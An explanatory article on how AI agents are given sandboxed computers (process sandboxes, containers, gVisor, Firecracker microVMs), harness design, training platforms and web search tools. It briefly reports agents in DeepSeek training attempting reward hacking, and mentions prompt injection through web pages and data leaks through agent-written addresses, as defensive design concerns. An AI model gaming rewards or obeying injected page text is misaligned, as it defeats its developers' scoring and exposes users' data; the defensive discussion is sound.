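# Virtual Machines and Outside Tools for AI Agents

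## What an agent's computer is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and continuing until the task is done. It needs a computer to run any program it writes, and a connection to whatever holds the information it looks up. The computer is usually a sandbox, a temporary machine in a data centre that is isolated from the systems around it.

### The loop

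A language model turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or visit a web page itself, so an ordinary program, called the harness, does those things for it. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as a search query or a shell command (a typed instruction to an operating system). The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single user message could set off hundreds of tool calls.

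The model usually runs on servers separate from the machine it operates. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) stress in *From model to agent* that a model can only propose tool calls, not execute them. In the hosted service they built at OpenAI, the company's servers pass each proposed command to a sandbox and stream the output back to the model. When Codex runs on a laptop, the harness and the commands run on the user's machine, and only the model is remote.

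The model therefore gets no information about the machine except what the harness returns. If a command prints a very long output, the harness may cut it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-character limit that keeps the beginning and the end and marks the gap. The growing prompt must also fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one call, so on long tasks the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. The complete history must then be stored elsewhere. *Scaling Managed Agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a design in which a session log outside both the harness and the sandbox records every event. After a crash, a new harness can read the log and continue from the last entry.

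### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and processes (running programs), and every program depends on it to read a file or send data over a network.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and the network. It looks like a separate computer from the inside, but its processes share the kernel of the host, the machine they run on. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that creates and runs virtual machines on a physical host, and it works with the processor to isolate each one from the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few simulated devices, so it starts fast and uses little memory.

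The choice between a container and a virtual machine matters when an agent runs code that nobody has checked. In a container, a serious flaw in the shared kernel could expose everything else on the host. A virtual machine puts another barrier between the code and the host, but adds overhead because it runs its own operating system. IT Brief New Zealand, reporting on tests by Google Cloud, notes this overhead and describes one microVM per agent as a common approach for untrusted work.

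"Sandbox" can refer to any of these, and product names don't reliably show which one a product uses. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) defines a code sandbox as a "virtualized computer environment", but the typical case it describes is a set of Docker containers, which share a kernel. Docker is best known for its container software, but its hosted product for coding agents runs on microVMs, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

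### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how fast solar power has grown in some country over the past ten years, and wants a chart. The agent must find the published statistic, download the table behind it, compute a growth rate and save the picture. On a hosted service the work could divide up like this:

| Step | Where it runs | Outside resource |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request and propose a search | Model servers | None |
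| Search for the statistic | Search tool on the provider's servers | Search engine |
| Open the page that reports it | Fetch tool on the provider's servers | Publisher's website |
| Download the table | Sandbox | Publisher's file server |
| Install a charting library, if the machine lacks one | Sandbox | Package registry or an internal mirror of it |
| Compute the growth rate | Sandbox | None |
| Draw the chart and save it as a file | Sandbox | None |
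| Write the answer | Model servers | None |

Every result goes back to the model before the next request comes out, so even this small errand takes six tool calls and seven model calls if nothing fails. (A model might well combine the calculation and the chart in one script.)

The compound annual growth rate is (last value ÷ first value)^(1/years) − 1. If output rose from 40 to 100 units in ten years, the rate is 2.5^(1/10) − 1, or about 9.6% a year. A model can attempt this calculation in plain text, but a script does it reliably, and a sceptical user can rerun the script.

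The agent contacts the publisher from two places because it handles web pages and large tables differently. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, the search and fetch tools in the company's hosted service run on its servers and return their output to the model as tool results. This works well for a web page but much less well for a large table, since every row would take up room in the prompt. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping such data in the sandbox, as files or in a small database, and giving the model a description of the columns so that it can retrieve the rows it needs. The agent therefore downloads the table to the sandbox separately.

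### Four decisions for the provider

Before the task can run, whoever provides the agent's computer has to settle four things: the machine, its network, its tools and its credentials.

The machine has a type of isolation, memory and a processor, a lifetime, and an image, which is the stored file system the sandbox starts from. The chart needs only Python and a plotting library. Building a special image for every type of task can take a lot of storage. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* cites up to 6 terabytes for thousands of software-engineering tasks, compared with about 1.1 gigabytes for a single general image on which the model installs whatever else it needs. Anthropic also lets developers list packages to install before the agent begins, and it starts every session in a new container that shares no files with any other.

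To install software as it works, an agent needs a machine that can reach a package registry, so the developer has to decide how much network access to allow. Anthropic recommends an allowlist, a list of the only destinations the sandbox may contact, unless the agent has to reach sites that nobody can name in advance. An agent that must find a statistic may need to reach such sites. In this service the allowlist also governs the search and fetch tools, so if the list is empty, searches return nothing and downloads fail. If the user already knows that the figure comes from the national statistics office, the developer can list that one site and lose little. Otherwise the developer can open the network and accept the risks Anthropic describes, including that anything in the sandbox can leave it and that text on a web page can steer the agent. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on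 Agent Platform sandbox environment*, its sandbox has no network access until the developer declares an allowlist.

Tools are the requests that the harness can carry out. An agent can do a great deal with just a shell, but search and company services usually come as separate tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which an agent discovers and calls outside tools and data sources. A sandbox does not necessarily restrict these separate tools. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Choosing a virtual machine carefully therefore does not fix a badly designed connection to an outside service such as a payroll system. Providers can also require a person to approve a tool call, although Anthropic lets shell commands run without approval by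 default.

Credentials are the passwords and keys that prove who is making a request. The solar table is public and needs none, but suppose the statistics office gave its data only to registered users with a key. Putting the key in the sandbox would be simplest, but any program that the agent writes or downloads could then read it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a system in which the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and a proxy (a server that makes requests on the sandbox's behalf) replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. Xu and colleagues explain that OpenAI's proxy does this only for approved destinations. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* adds that a company with its own sandboxes can run a similar proxy itself. Keeping the key out of the sandbox protects it from theft, but the agent can still make every request that the key permits.

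### From a search box to a whole machine

Agents have only recently been given a whole computer. In 2021 OpenAI's WebGPT could search the web and read the pages it found, and in 2023 Meta's Toolformer could call a calculator, a search engine and a few similar services, but neither could run its own programs. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), when the company opened its Claude models to developers in 2023, the service only took in and returned text, and anyone who wanted an agent had to write the loop. OpenAI's code interpreter let models run programs, but only in Python, while its later shell tool could also run other languages and start a server. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that works directly on a programmer's files, and then offered the same harness to developers building other agents. Those developers still had to find somewhere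 to host their agents, and during 2026 providers increasingly sold the harness and the machine together as a service. Carey and Carroll of the network company Cloudflare write in *Your agent needs a computer, not a container* that at the start of the year the whole agent normally ran inside a container, but within months harnesses were moving out and calling the sandbox as a tool.

An agent in late 2026 normally gets its own sandboxed Linux system with a shell, files that persist between steps, the common programming languages, a network connection that the developer can restrict, and separate tools for search and outside services. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* lists four versions of Python, along with Node.js, Go, Rust and Java, as preinstalled. Some agents get more. *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, by Nelle and Robbins, describes how the coding company Cursor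 gives each of its cloud agents a virtual machine with a full development environment and a remote desktop. The agent can open the software it has just changed, click through it and record a video for the programmer. Cursor reports that these agents create more than 30% of the code changes it accepts into its product.

Others think that a full machine for every agent is wasteful. Carey and Carroll argue that there is nowhere near enough computing capacity to give every user's agent a container, and want agents to need one for less than 10% of their work. The rest would run in isolates, light compartments for JavaScript code that start and stop very quickly. Cloudflare sells isolates, so it has an interest in this view, but it is not alone in worrying about scale. Google Cloud reports that the number of agent sandboxes on its container platform grew more than 16-fold in under five months after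 a preview in November 2025 (presumably from a small base). By October 2026, Google Cloud engineers Venkatapathy and Jnagal were presenting a service meant for hundreds of millions of agents (*Agent Compute Engine deep dive*, 2026).

### What the evidence can show

Most of what outsiders know about these machines comes from the companies that sell them, whose documentation is uneven. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found MCP support for 20 agents but descriptions of sandbox or virtual-machine isolation for only nine. Some of the other 21 may well have sound isolation that their makers never described. The researchers did not test the products, and when they asked the companies for corrections, only four sent substantive comments.

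Published designs show what engineers intended and why. They are good evidence about the options and trade-offs, but weaker evidence that a system behaves as its makers describe. Comparing startup time, memory use and price requires measurements, which may not carry over to other hardware or workloads.

Controlled experiments can test whether a computer or a search engine makes an agent better at its work. They change one part of the set-up while keeping the model and tasks the same, and can establish an effect only for the models and tasks chosen. Security tests use a similar method, exposing agents to hostile web pages and tool results and measuring how often they fail against the attacks the testers thought to try. A low failure rate is reassuring only to the extent that real attackers would try the same things.

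Incidents and records from real use avoid the artificial conditions of a test. An incident proves that a particular failure can happen outside a test, but it does not show how often, because failure reports seldom include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

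## Published designs of the machine

When the script in the solar example saves its chart, Python sends a kernel requests to open a file and write the picture into it. Requests from a program to a kernel are called system calls. Every sandbox has to handle them, so following one file write through different designs shows which code separates an agent from the host.

### One file write in four sandboxes

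The lightest design is an operating-system sandbox around a single process. The script runs on the host, and its system calls go directly to the host's kernel. When the script tries to open the chart file, the kernel checks the request against a policy attached to the process, such as "write only inside the project folder". If the policy allows the request, the kernel writes the chart to the real folder on the host's disk. If not, the script gets an error, which the harness returns to the model. Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux are mechanisms of this kind. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among the products whose built-in sandboxes rely on the operating system or a language runtime for isolation, without a separate kernel.

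This design doesn't start a second operating system, so it should slow the script very little. Its weakness is that the script can still reach the host's kernel. The developers of gVisor, a competing kind of sandbox, warn that such a program is "only one system call away from host compromise", because a policy cannot stop an attack that goes through a permitted call. A stricter policy exposes less of the kernel but breaks any program that needs the forbidden calls. An engineer can find a decent compromise for one known program, but an agent may install and run almost anything, so its policy has to permit most system calls.

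In a container, the script's system calls also go to the host's kernel, but the container's files are stacked in layers, with the image's read-only layers at the bottom and one writable layer on top. The kernel puts the new chart in the writable layer. As gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) explains, destroying the container also destroys that layer, so anyone who wants to keep the chart has to copy it out first.

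Containers start quickly and run ordinary Linux software at close to full speed, but they face the same compromise over system calls. An operator who blocks only a few calls leaves much of the host's kernel exposed, but blocking many will break software. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, cite a finding that a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, needed 224 different system calls to run without problems, while a trivial program needs 15.

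gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in the way. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements the functions of Linux in the Go language. When the script asks to open the chart file, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry handles it. In the standard arrangement that gVisor's *Security Model* describes, the Sentry cannot open files on the host. It asks a separate process, the Gofer, which opens the file and passes back a handle, and the Sentry then writes the picture through that handle with a system call of its own. An operator can also give the sandbox a writable overlay, in which case, according to gVisor's *Filesystem*, all changes stay in the overlay and the files underneath remain as they were. To break out, an attacker would need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code.

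How much gVisor slows a script depends on what the script does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure calculation, since the processor runs those instructions directly, but system calls, file operations and network traffic are slower. A script that computes growth rates for a minute therefore runs at almost full speed, while one that opens thousands of small files is delayed a little by each. Most of the guide's charts come from tests of an older method of intercepting system calls, which has by far the highest overhead, so they probably overstate the current slowdown. gVisor (2023) also reports that avoiding requests to the Gofer made one common file call more than twice as fast, but warns against expecting the same gain in real applications.

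gVisor's other cost is compatibility, because a program cannot use a Linux feature that the Sentry lacks. Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested this at scale. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 test cases from ten collections of programming tasks, once in ordinary containers and once in gVisor. The ordinary containers passed 86.78% of them and gVisor 85.18%. Some of the gap came from missing system calls, and some from subtle errors. One error made tmux, a terminal program in every agent's container, use 96.6% of a processor core when it should have used almost none. After the engineers fixed what they found, gVisor passed 86.91%.

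Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to gVisor barely reduces correctness. That is fair for these tasks, though the nearly equal totals combine differences in both directions. In one collection of 7,046 cases, gVisor still passed about 65 fewer than ordinary containers, and in another of 21,336 it passed about 94 more. Some of the surplus is presumably luck, since they found tests that pass or fail at random in any environment. They also measured the final score on the same cases that had exposed the bugs, so new software could still run into unfixed gaps.

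Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), isolates the script in a microVM. The script's system call goes to the guest kernel, the microVM's own copy of Linux, which manages the file system and works out which blocks of its virtual disk have to change. The guest kernel sends those blocks to a simulated disk device, and the Firecracker process on the host passes them to the host's kernel to store. The host therefore receives requests to write numbered blocks, never a request to open a chart file. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security, because file systems are large and complex, and a guest that can only read and write blocks can't reach much of the host's kernel.

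Several layers separate the script from the host: the guest kernel (which the design treats as untrusted), the processor's support for virtual machines, the part of Linux that manages them, and Firecracker itself. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, an older general-purpose program that does the same job. A wrapper called the jailer also limits the Firecracker process to 24 system calls, so an attacker who took over Firecracker would still have few ways to reach the host.

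The performance figures in the 2020 paper are out of date, but many later descriptions of microVMs still repeat them. Firecracker booted in less than 125 milliseconds and used only a few megabytes of extra memory per machine. Its disk handled about 13,000 small reads a second, while the physical disk could handle over 340,000. Network throughput was about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host. Large writes looked fast partly because that version did not force data onto the disk when a program requested it, so a crash could lose a file that the program had treated as saved. Agache and colleagues disclosed both disk problems and expected to fix them.

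The AWS team measured boot time as how long a stripped-down kernel took to reach its first program, with no network attached. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) found that starting a Firecracker machine inside the software that production services use took 700 to 1,300 milliseconds, because that process has more steps, such as attaching another disk that holds the container image. Both measurements can be right, but a user waiting for an agent's computer will wait closer to the longer time.

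Compatibility with Linux programs is good because they run on a real Linux kernel. The only software AWS found that failed in a microVM had special hardware requirements. The 2020 version had no simulated display or graphics processor and could not boot Windows without significant changes, so an agent that needed a display, a graphics processor or Windows had to use a fuller virtual machine.

### From image to deletion

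A sandbox begins with a request that specifies what to build, whatever type of isolation it uses. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, and includes a short example. The request specifies an image prepared for one software project and limits the sandbox to four processor cores and 4,096 megabytes of memory. It also sets the sandbox to stop after 300 idle seconds and allows access to the public registry of Python packages but not to the one for JavaScript. Three more lines start the container, run a command and stop the container.

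DeepSeek divides an image into a base with the operating system, a workspace with the task's code, and toolkits such as the harness. It stores each part as a separate read-only layer and stacks the layers when a sandbox starts, so engineers can update a toolkit by rebuilding one layer. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 bases and 102,171 workspaces. If engineers had packed a toolkit into every workspace image, each update to it would have meant rebuilding about 100,000 images.

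A sandbox can start without its whole image. In samples for five programming languages, programs read only 4.2% to 13.3% of the data in their images. DeepSeek's platform therefore leaves the rest in shared storage until a program reads it. When Huang and colleagues instead copied complete images to each server in advance, their test took 1.7 times as long.

The platform then attaches storage and a network connection. DeepSeek puts the writable layer on the server's own disk because its shared storage handles small writes badly. It applies the network rules before it launches the sandbox. Firecracker can also limit each microVM's disk and network traffic, so that a busy microVM does not slow down others on the same server.

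Now the machine can start. A provider can boot it from nothing, restore it from a snapshot, or take one that is already running from a reserve pool. The size of the pool follows from a simple rule, which Agache and colleagues use for Lambda, the AWS service that runs customers' short programs:

machines in reserve = new machines needed per second × seconds to start one

If a provider needs eight new machines a second and each takes 0.125 seconds to start, one machine in reserve is enough on average. If starting a machine took a full second, the provider would need eight. A fast boot therefore saves memory even for a provider that hides the wait from its customers, because fewer machines sit idle in reserve.

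While a sandbox runs, files, installed packages and background programs persist between commands. The median container on DeepSeek's platform lasts 17.4 minutes, although one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. The platform destroys the machine on request or when its time runs out, so the agent or the harness first has to save anything of value by copying files out, sending code to a repository, or taking a snapshot. Google Cloud's managed sandbox expires seven days after the last interaction, while AWS recycled each Lambda machine after at most 12 hours.

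### Pausing and branching with snapshots

A snapshot can cover the disk alone or the disk and the memory. A disk snapshot preserves files and installed packages, but a machine restored from it must restart its programs. Google Cloud uses an environment snapshot to keep the packages an agent has installed. A snapshot that includes memory also preserves running programs, so the machine continues from where it stopped. Alibaba Cloud's *Agent Sandbox*, a commercial service with microVM-level isolation, can hibernate a machine with its memory intact, resume it later, and make copies from a checkpoint.

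Suppose an agent has started a test server and can't continue without approval from a person who has gone home. The idle machine uses almost no processor time but still occupies memory. The provider can save a snapshot, give the memory to someone else, and restore the machine in the morning with the test server still running.

Snapshots also let an agent try several approaches from the same starting point. An agent might spend ten minutes installing packages and reproducing a bug, and then see two plausible fixes. The harness can take a snapshot, start two machines from it, and have the agent try one fix in each. The attempts don't repeat the setup and can't affect each other's files. The agent keeps the version that passes the tests. If the two machines share the unchanged data and store only their own edits, the second takes much less storage than a full copy.

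Restoring a machine does not undo anything outside it, such as sending an email or deleting a record from a company's database. The harness must also restore the matching point in the conversation, or the model will work from a history that mentions files the machine no longer has. This is one reason to store the history outside the sandbox.

### Where the harness runs

Anthropic's Managed Agents, which the company described in April 2026, originally kept everything in one container: the harness, the session log, and the sandbox in which its Claude models ran code. This let the harness edit files with ordinary system calls and spared the engineers from designing connections between separate services.

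If the container failed, the session was lost. If the container stopped responding, Anthropic's engineers could not tell from outside whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a lost network message or a container that had gone offline. To find out, they had to open a shell inside the container, which often held a customer's data, so in practice they could not debug it. The harness also assumed that all the files it needed were stored alongside it, so a customer who wanted Claude to work on machines in a private network had to either connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

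The engineers therefore separated the three parts and joined them with a handful of calls:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `provision({resources})` | Creates a sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a command or other tool and returns text |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `getSession(id)` | Retrieves the log of a session |
| `getEvents()` | Retrieves a chosen stretch of the log |
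| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |

If a sandbox fails while running a command, the harness reports the failure to Claude like any other tool error. If Claude decides to try again, the harness provisions a new sandbox. The recipe rebuilds only the starting state, so edits stored only in the failed sandbox are presumably lost, and Claude has to repeat them.

If the harness fails, the service starts a replacement with `wake` and retrieves the log with `getSession`. This works because the harness stores nothing that must survive a failure. The log is the only part the service cannot replace. Anthropic guarantees that it is durable but does not explain how, or what would happen if it were lost.

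After the harness shortens the history to fit the prompt, it can still use `getEvents` to recover details it left out, including any that turn out to matter.

Separating the parts also made the service faster. In the old design, Claude could not begin a session until the container had copied the code repository, started its processes and fetched pending events, even if the user only wanted an answer to a question. In the new design, Claude begins at once, and the harness creates a sandbox only when Claude requests one. Anthropic reports that time to first token, the wait between accepting a task and producing the first piece of a reply, fell by roughly 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed.

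The median wait for the first token fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile by more than 90%. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since sessions that never use a sandbox no longer wait for one. But the company doesn't give the times in seconds or the number of sessions, or say whether anything else changed in the same period. The figures also cover only the wait for the first token. An agent that needs a sandbox still has to wait for it later, so the total time for a programming task may have fallen much less.

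Keeping the harness outside the sandbox also has security benefits, including that the sandbox need not hold any credentials. In *Agent Sandbox*, a design for the container-management system Kubernetes, the program that runs the agent's loop stays in a trusted cluster and sends each piece of generated code to a gVisor sandbox, so that hostile code cannot reach the cluster's control systems.

Keeping the harness inside the sandbox still has some advantages. When the harness runs outside, each boundary adds another service that can fail, and if there are several sandboxes, the model must be able to keep track of them. Anthropic says it began with a single container partly because earlier models could not do this. On a personal computer, keeping the harness inside also extends the sandbox's protection to the harness and any extensions it loads.

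### Cursor, Cloudflare and SideKernel

Three designs from 2026 show how much the right machine depends on the work. Cursor gives every cloud agent a full virtual machine with a desktop, Cloudflare tries to avoid starting even a container, and SideKernel runs a microVM on the user's Mac.

Cursor mainly argues that an agent needs to use the software it writes, because a test run from a shell may not reveal a misplaced button. Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that spent 45 minutes testing the company's documentation website, including the search box, the menus and the switch between light and dark themes. The programmer can take control of the agent's desktop, test the change by hand and then give control back.

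Running these machines in the cloud also stops agents from competing with each other and the programmer for one laptop's memory and processor. Cursor's *Capabilities* explains that an agent can take a snapshot of a machine after verifying the set-up. An agent can also end its turn and wait up to 180 days for an event, such as a reviewer's comment, before continuing the same conversation. All this is expensive for an agent that only has to edit a text file. Cursor chose its own examples, and nearly all of them are software projects with a graphical interface.

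In Cloudflare's design, each agent has a workspace, which is a virtual file system stored in a small database. Two environments can work on these files. One is an isolate, in which a translator turns shell commands into JavaScript, and the other is a container with a full Linux system. For each command, the model chooses an environment using a description of what each can do. Sorting a table can happen in the isolate, for example, while a command that needs a compiled Linux program runs in the container. The system synchronises the files, so the agent can switch environments in the middle of a task.

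Carey and Carroll write that leading models are very good at choosing between the environments, but they give no figures. The design was an early preview when they described it, and their 10% limit on container use was still a goal. AWS had considered this kind of isolation for Lambda and rejected it because its customers' programs included arbitrary Linux software, which a JavaScript compartment cannot run. Agache and colleagues also noted that running several customers' code in one process makes it harder to resist attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. Cloudflare can avoid the compatibility problem by using a container when an agent needs one. Whether the design saves money depends on how often that happens.

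SideKernel is meant for people who run coding agents on their own computers without a sandbox. Prasakis, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, informally surveyed 68 people who used coding agents. Of these, 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 had never used one. Prasakis recruited them largely through personal and university contacts, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Current and former sandbox users complained most about networking, having to set everything up again, and sharing files.

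SideKernel is designed to make a microVM feel like the Mac it runs on. One command starts a new microVM with a small Linux kernel, access to the current folder, and Claude Code ready to run. If the agent starts a web server, the user can open it in the Mac's browser without further steps. The microVM is disposable, but typing `save` stores installed packages and settings in a layer that SideKernel adds to later microVMs.

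The shared folder is convenient, but it is also the design's largest risk. A chart that the agent saves there appears on the Mac immediately, but the agent can also read, change or delete anything else in the folder. The separate kernel protects the rest of the computer but not those files. SideKernel also shares the folder as a file system, which exposes more of the host's code than Firecracker's numbered blocks do. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a programmer who wants to see each edit as it happens, particularly if the project has a backup.

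Prasakis tested SideKernel and four similar products on 23 functions, such as pasting an image into the sandbox or keeping packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker's product each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Docker's product did better on network controls because it lets users list permitted websites, whereas SideKernel can only block everything except Claude's own service. The scores do not show which sandbox is safest. Prasakis acknowledges having built one of the competitors, derived the tests from the same complaints that had shaped it, and counted whether a function existed, however awkward it was to use.

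### Training platforms

The largest published designs are for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. If the task is to repair software, each attempt needs its own computer, and a batch of attempts starts at the same time.

A single unit of DeepSeek's platform has about 160 servers and creates about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with some 380,000 running at the peak, or roughly 2,400 per server. It can create more than 5,000 a second, which Huang and colleagues say is necessary because one training job may request up to 32,000 at once. Each server can run thousands of sandboxes because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. About 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of their requested processor capacity on average, so DeepSeek can assign the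 same processor to many of them.

DeepSeek did not settle on one kind of isolation. The people who set up a training task choose among four:

| Type of sandbox | Typical work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made container, reused | Short scripts and compilation | Weak separation between tasks |
| New container | Software projects and general tool use | Shared kernel |
| Firecracker microVM | Security tasks and computer use | More memory, slower start |
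| Full virtual machine | Android, graphics, complete commercial systems | Highest overhead |

The containers run inside virtual machines, so an agent that broke out of its container would reach the virtual machine's kernel before the server's. This uses fewer resources than giving every agent its own virtual machine, but a single flaw could still expose all the containers in the same virtual machine.

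DeepSeek's training setup also separates the model from the sandbox, much as Anthropic's service does. The models run on graphics processors that another job may claim at any time, while the sandboxes run on ordinary servers and keep their state until the model resumes. One gateway carries all traffic between the two groups. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, says that demand grew to millions of sandboxes at once and that improvements raised the number of containers a server could run without a measurable loss of performance from about 1,000 to more than 2,500. Agents in training frequently crashed their environments by accident or tried reward hacking, which means seeking a high score without doing the task properly. DeepSeek responded by tightening each sandbox's file and network permissions.

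Alibaba's *Let It Flow* (2025) gives less detail about the machines. It describes three systems that work together: ROCK creates and runs the sandboxes, ROLL trains the model, and iFlow CLI manages what the model sees of each result. Alibaba Cloud's separate commercial service is advertised as able to create up to 15,000 sandboxes a minute, or 250 a second. DeepSeek's figure is far higher, but it is a peak on a private system, so the two figures can't be used to tell which technology is faster.

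Other training teams have made different choices. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. Tan and colleagues prefer gVisor to microVMs partly because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, while microVMs, they say, need a physical server to themselves. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes an engine that uses both gVisor and Kata, a system that runs containers in light virtual machines, and reports a start-up time of 100 milliseconds. *InfiX-V1* (2026) gives each training task its own microVM and prepares images in advance. *NitroBox* argues that existing sandboxes are too slow for training, partly because they include features that a company training its own model doesn't need, such as keeping different customers apart.

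These teams all give sensible reasons, but they did not run the same tasks on each other's systems. Tan and colleagues call gVisor cheaper than microVMs, but they compared it only with ordinary containers and gave no measurements for microVMs. Huang and colleagues tested their platform with some of its improvements switched off, which shows that those improvements help DeepSeek but does not show that DeepSeek's approach beats Tencent's. *InfiX-V1* presents the creation of more than 100,000 sandboxes as evidence of reliability without saying how many failed. Teams choose which results to publish, and they have little reason to write up designs they tried and abandoned. The Firecracker team did better than most in their old paper. They tested two competing systems on the same server, published the scripts and data, and reported the disk and network tests in which Firecracker came last.

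## Published designs for search, data and other outside services

The sandbox in the solar example can compute a growth rate and draw a chart, but the figures have to come from outside it, through search tools, page fetchers, reference works or company services. Any of these connections can also bring in bad information or leak private data, so their designers have to decide what to block as well as what to provide.

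### One web search from query to answer

The model first writes a query, perhaps the country's name followed by "annual solar generation", and the harness passes it to a search service. Crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages automatically, have already collected pages into an index, and the service ranks these pages by how well they seem to match the query. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for a tool in Amazon's model-hosting service, describes the results as titles, addresses and short excerpts. The harness adds these results to the prompt. If nothing looks useful, the model can reword the query and search again.

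Suppose one search result is the statistics office's annual energy report. When the model requests that page, a fetcher retrieves it, removes the menus and formatting, and returns the text. OpenAI's *Web search* describes three actions: searching, opening a page, and finding something within a page. The last action lets the model go straight to the solar table in a long report.

Often only part of a web page enters the model's context. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* estimates that an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), a large documentation page about 25,000, and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. OpenAI limits the context for web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models that can handle more, so one such paper could nearly fill it. Developers can limit how much text Anthropic's tool includes. Newer versions of the tool also let Claude write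 a short program that selects the relevant passages first. This saves tokens, but the model can miss relevant text if the program searches for the wrong heading.

Errors can occur at any of these steps, and the source page itself may be wrong. The index may be older than the latest report, and an excerpt may give a number without its unit. Anthropic's fetch tool caches pages, so it may return an outdated copy. It also can't read pages that build their content with JavaScript, so an interactive chart may be missing from the text. Tables in a PDF can lose their columns when a program extracts the words.

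The final answer may not show any of this. In the earlier example, output rose from 40 to 100 units in ten years, about 9.6% a year. Suppose the fetcher returns last year's table, which ends at 92 units after nine years. If the agent still calculates the growth rate over ten years, it gets 8.7%, which looks just as believable.

Citations make such errors easier to catch. OpenAI's tool cites sources in the answer and can also list every address the model consulted. Anthropic's can point to the exact passage. Neither tool guarantees that the model understood what it cited. AWS writes that when the results don't support an answer, the model tells the user so instead of filling the gap from its training data. That is the right behaviour, but AWS doesn't say how reliably models follow it.

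Anthropic's fetcher opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in the user's message or in earlier search results. If Claude finds a 2025 table and guesses the address of the 2026 one by changing the year, the fetcher won't open it. Anthropic imposes this rule because an agent that could write its own addresses could leak private data by putting it in them. The company acknowledges that some risk remains.

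### Live pages, browsers, caches and fixed collections

A developer can give an agent the web in four main ways:

| Method | Freshness | Repeatability | Cost | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live fetching | Current, apart from caching | Poor, because pages change | Mostly tokens | The website receives the request, and its text reaches the model |
| Full browser | Current, including interactive pages | Usually the worst | A desktop and many model calls | Highest, especially with a logged-in account |
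| Cached access | As old as the stored copy | Good until the provider updates its copies | Mostly tokens and search fees | The search provider receives the query, but the website need not |
| Fixed collection | Frozen | Best | Collecting, storing and indexing documents | Lowest, if everything stays inside the sandbox |

Live fetching suits questions that need current data, such as this morning's electricity price. But two runs an hour apart may retrieve different text, and nobody can later check what the first run retrieved unless the session log includes it.

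A browser runs a page's JavaScript, so it can display interactive charts, and it can also fill in forms and press buttons. Cursor's cloud agents have a browser on their desktops. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for its next step (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). This is a slow and expensive way to read a table, but it may be the only way to book a train. Another drawback is that once the user has logged in, the agent can do most things the account allows.

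Cached access gives the agent copies of pages that the search provider saved earlier. OpenAI's *Web search* guide lists live, cached and disabled modes for its hosted agents, with live as the default. AWS answers searches and page requests from its own snapshot of the web, so queries do not leave its systems. Microsoft's *Web search* warns that the company's data protection addendum does not cover data that the tool sends to Bing. A hospital or law firm might care more about this gap in data protection than about how fresh the pages are.

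Some web access settings don't do what their names suggest. An AWS customer can give an agent permission to reach the live web, but for now AWS still answers every request from stored copies. OpenAI's older preview tool ignores the cache-only setting and behaves as if the developer had allowed live access.

If a page contains a prompt injection, meaning text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction, the cached copy contains it too, so caching doesn't make the page safe.

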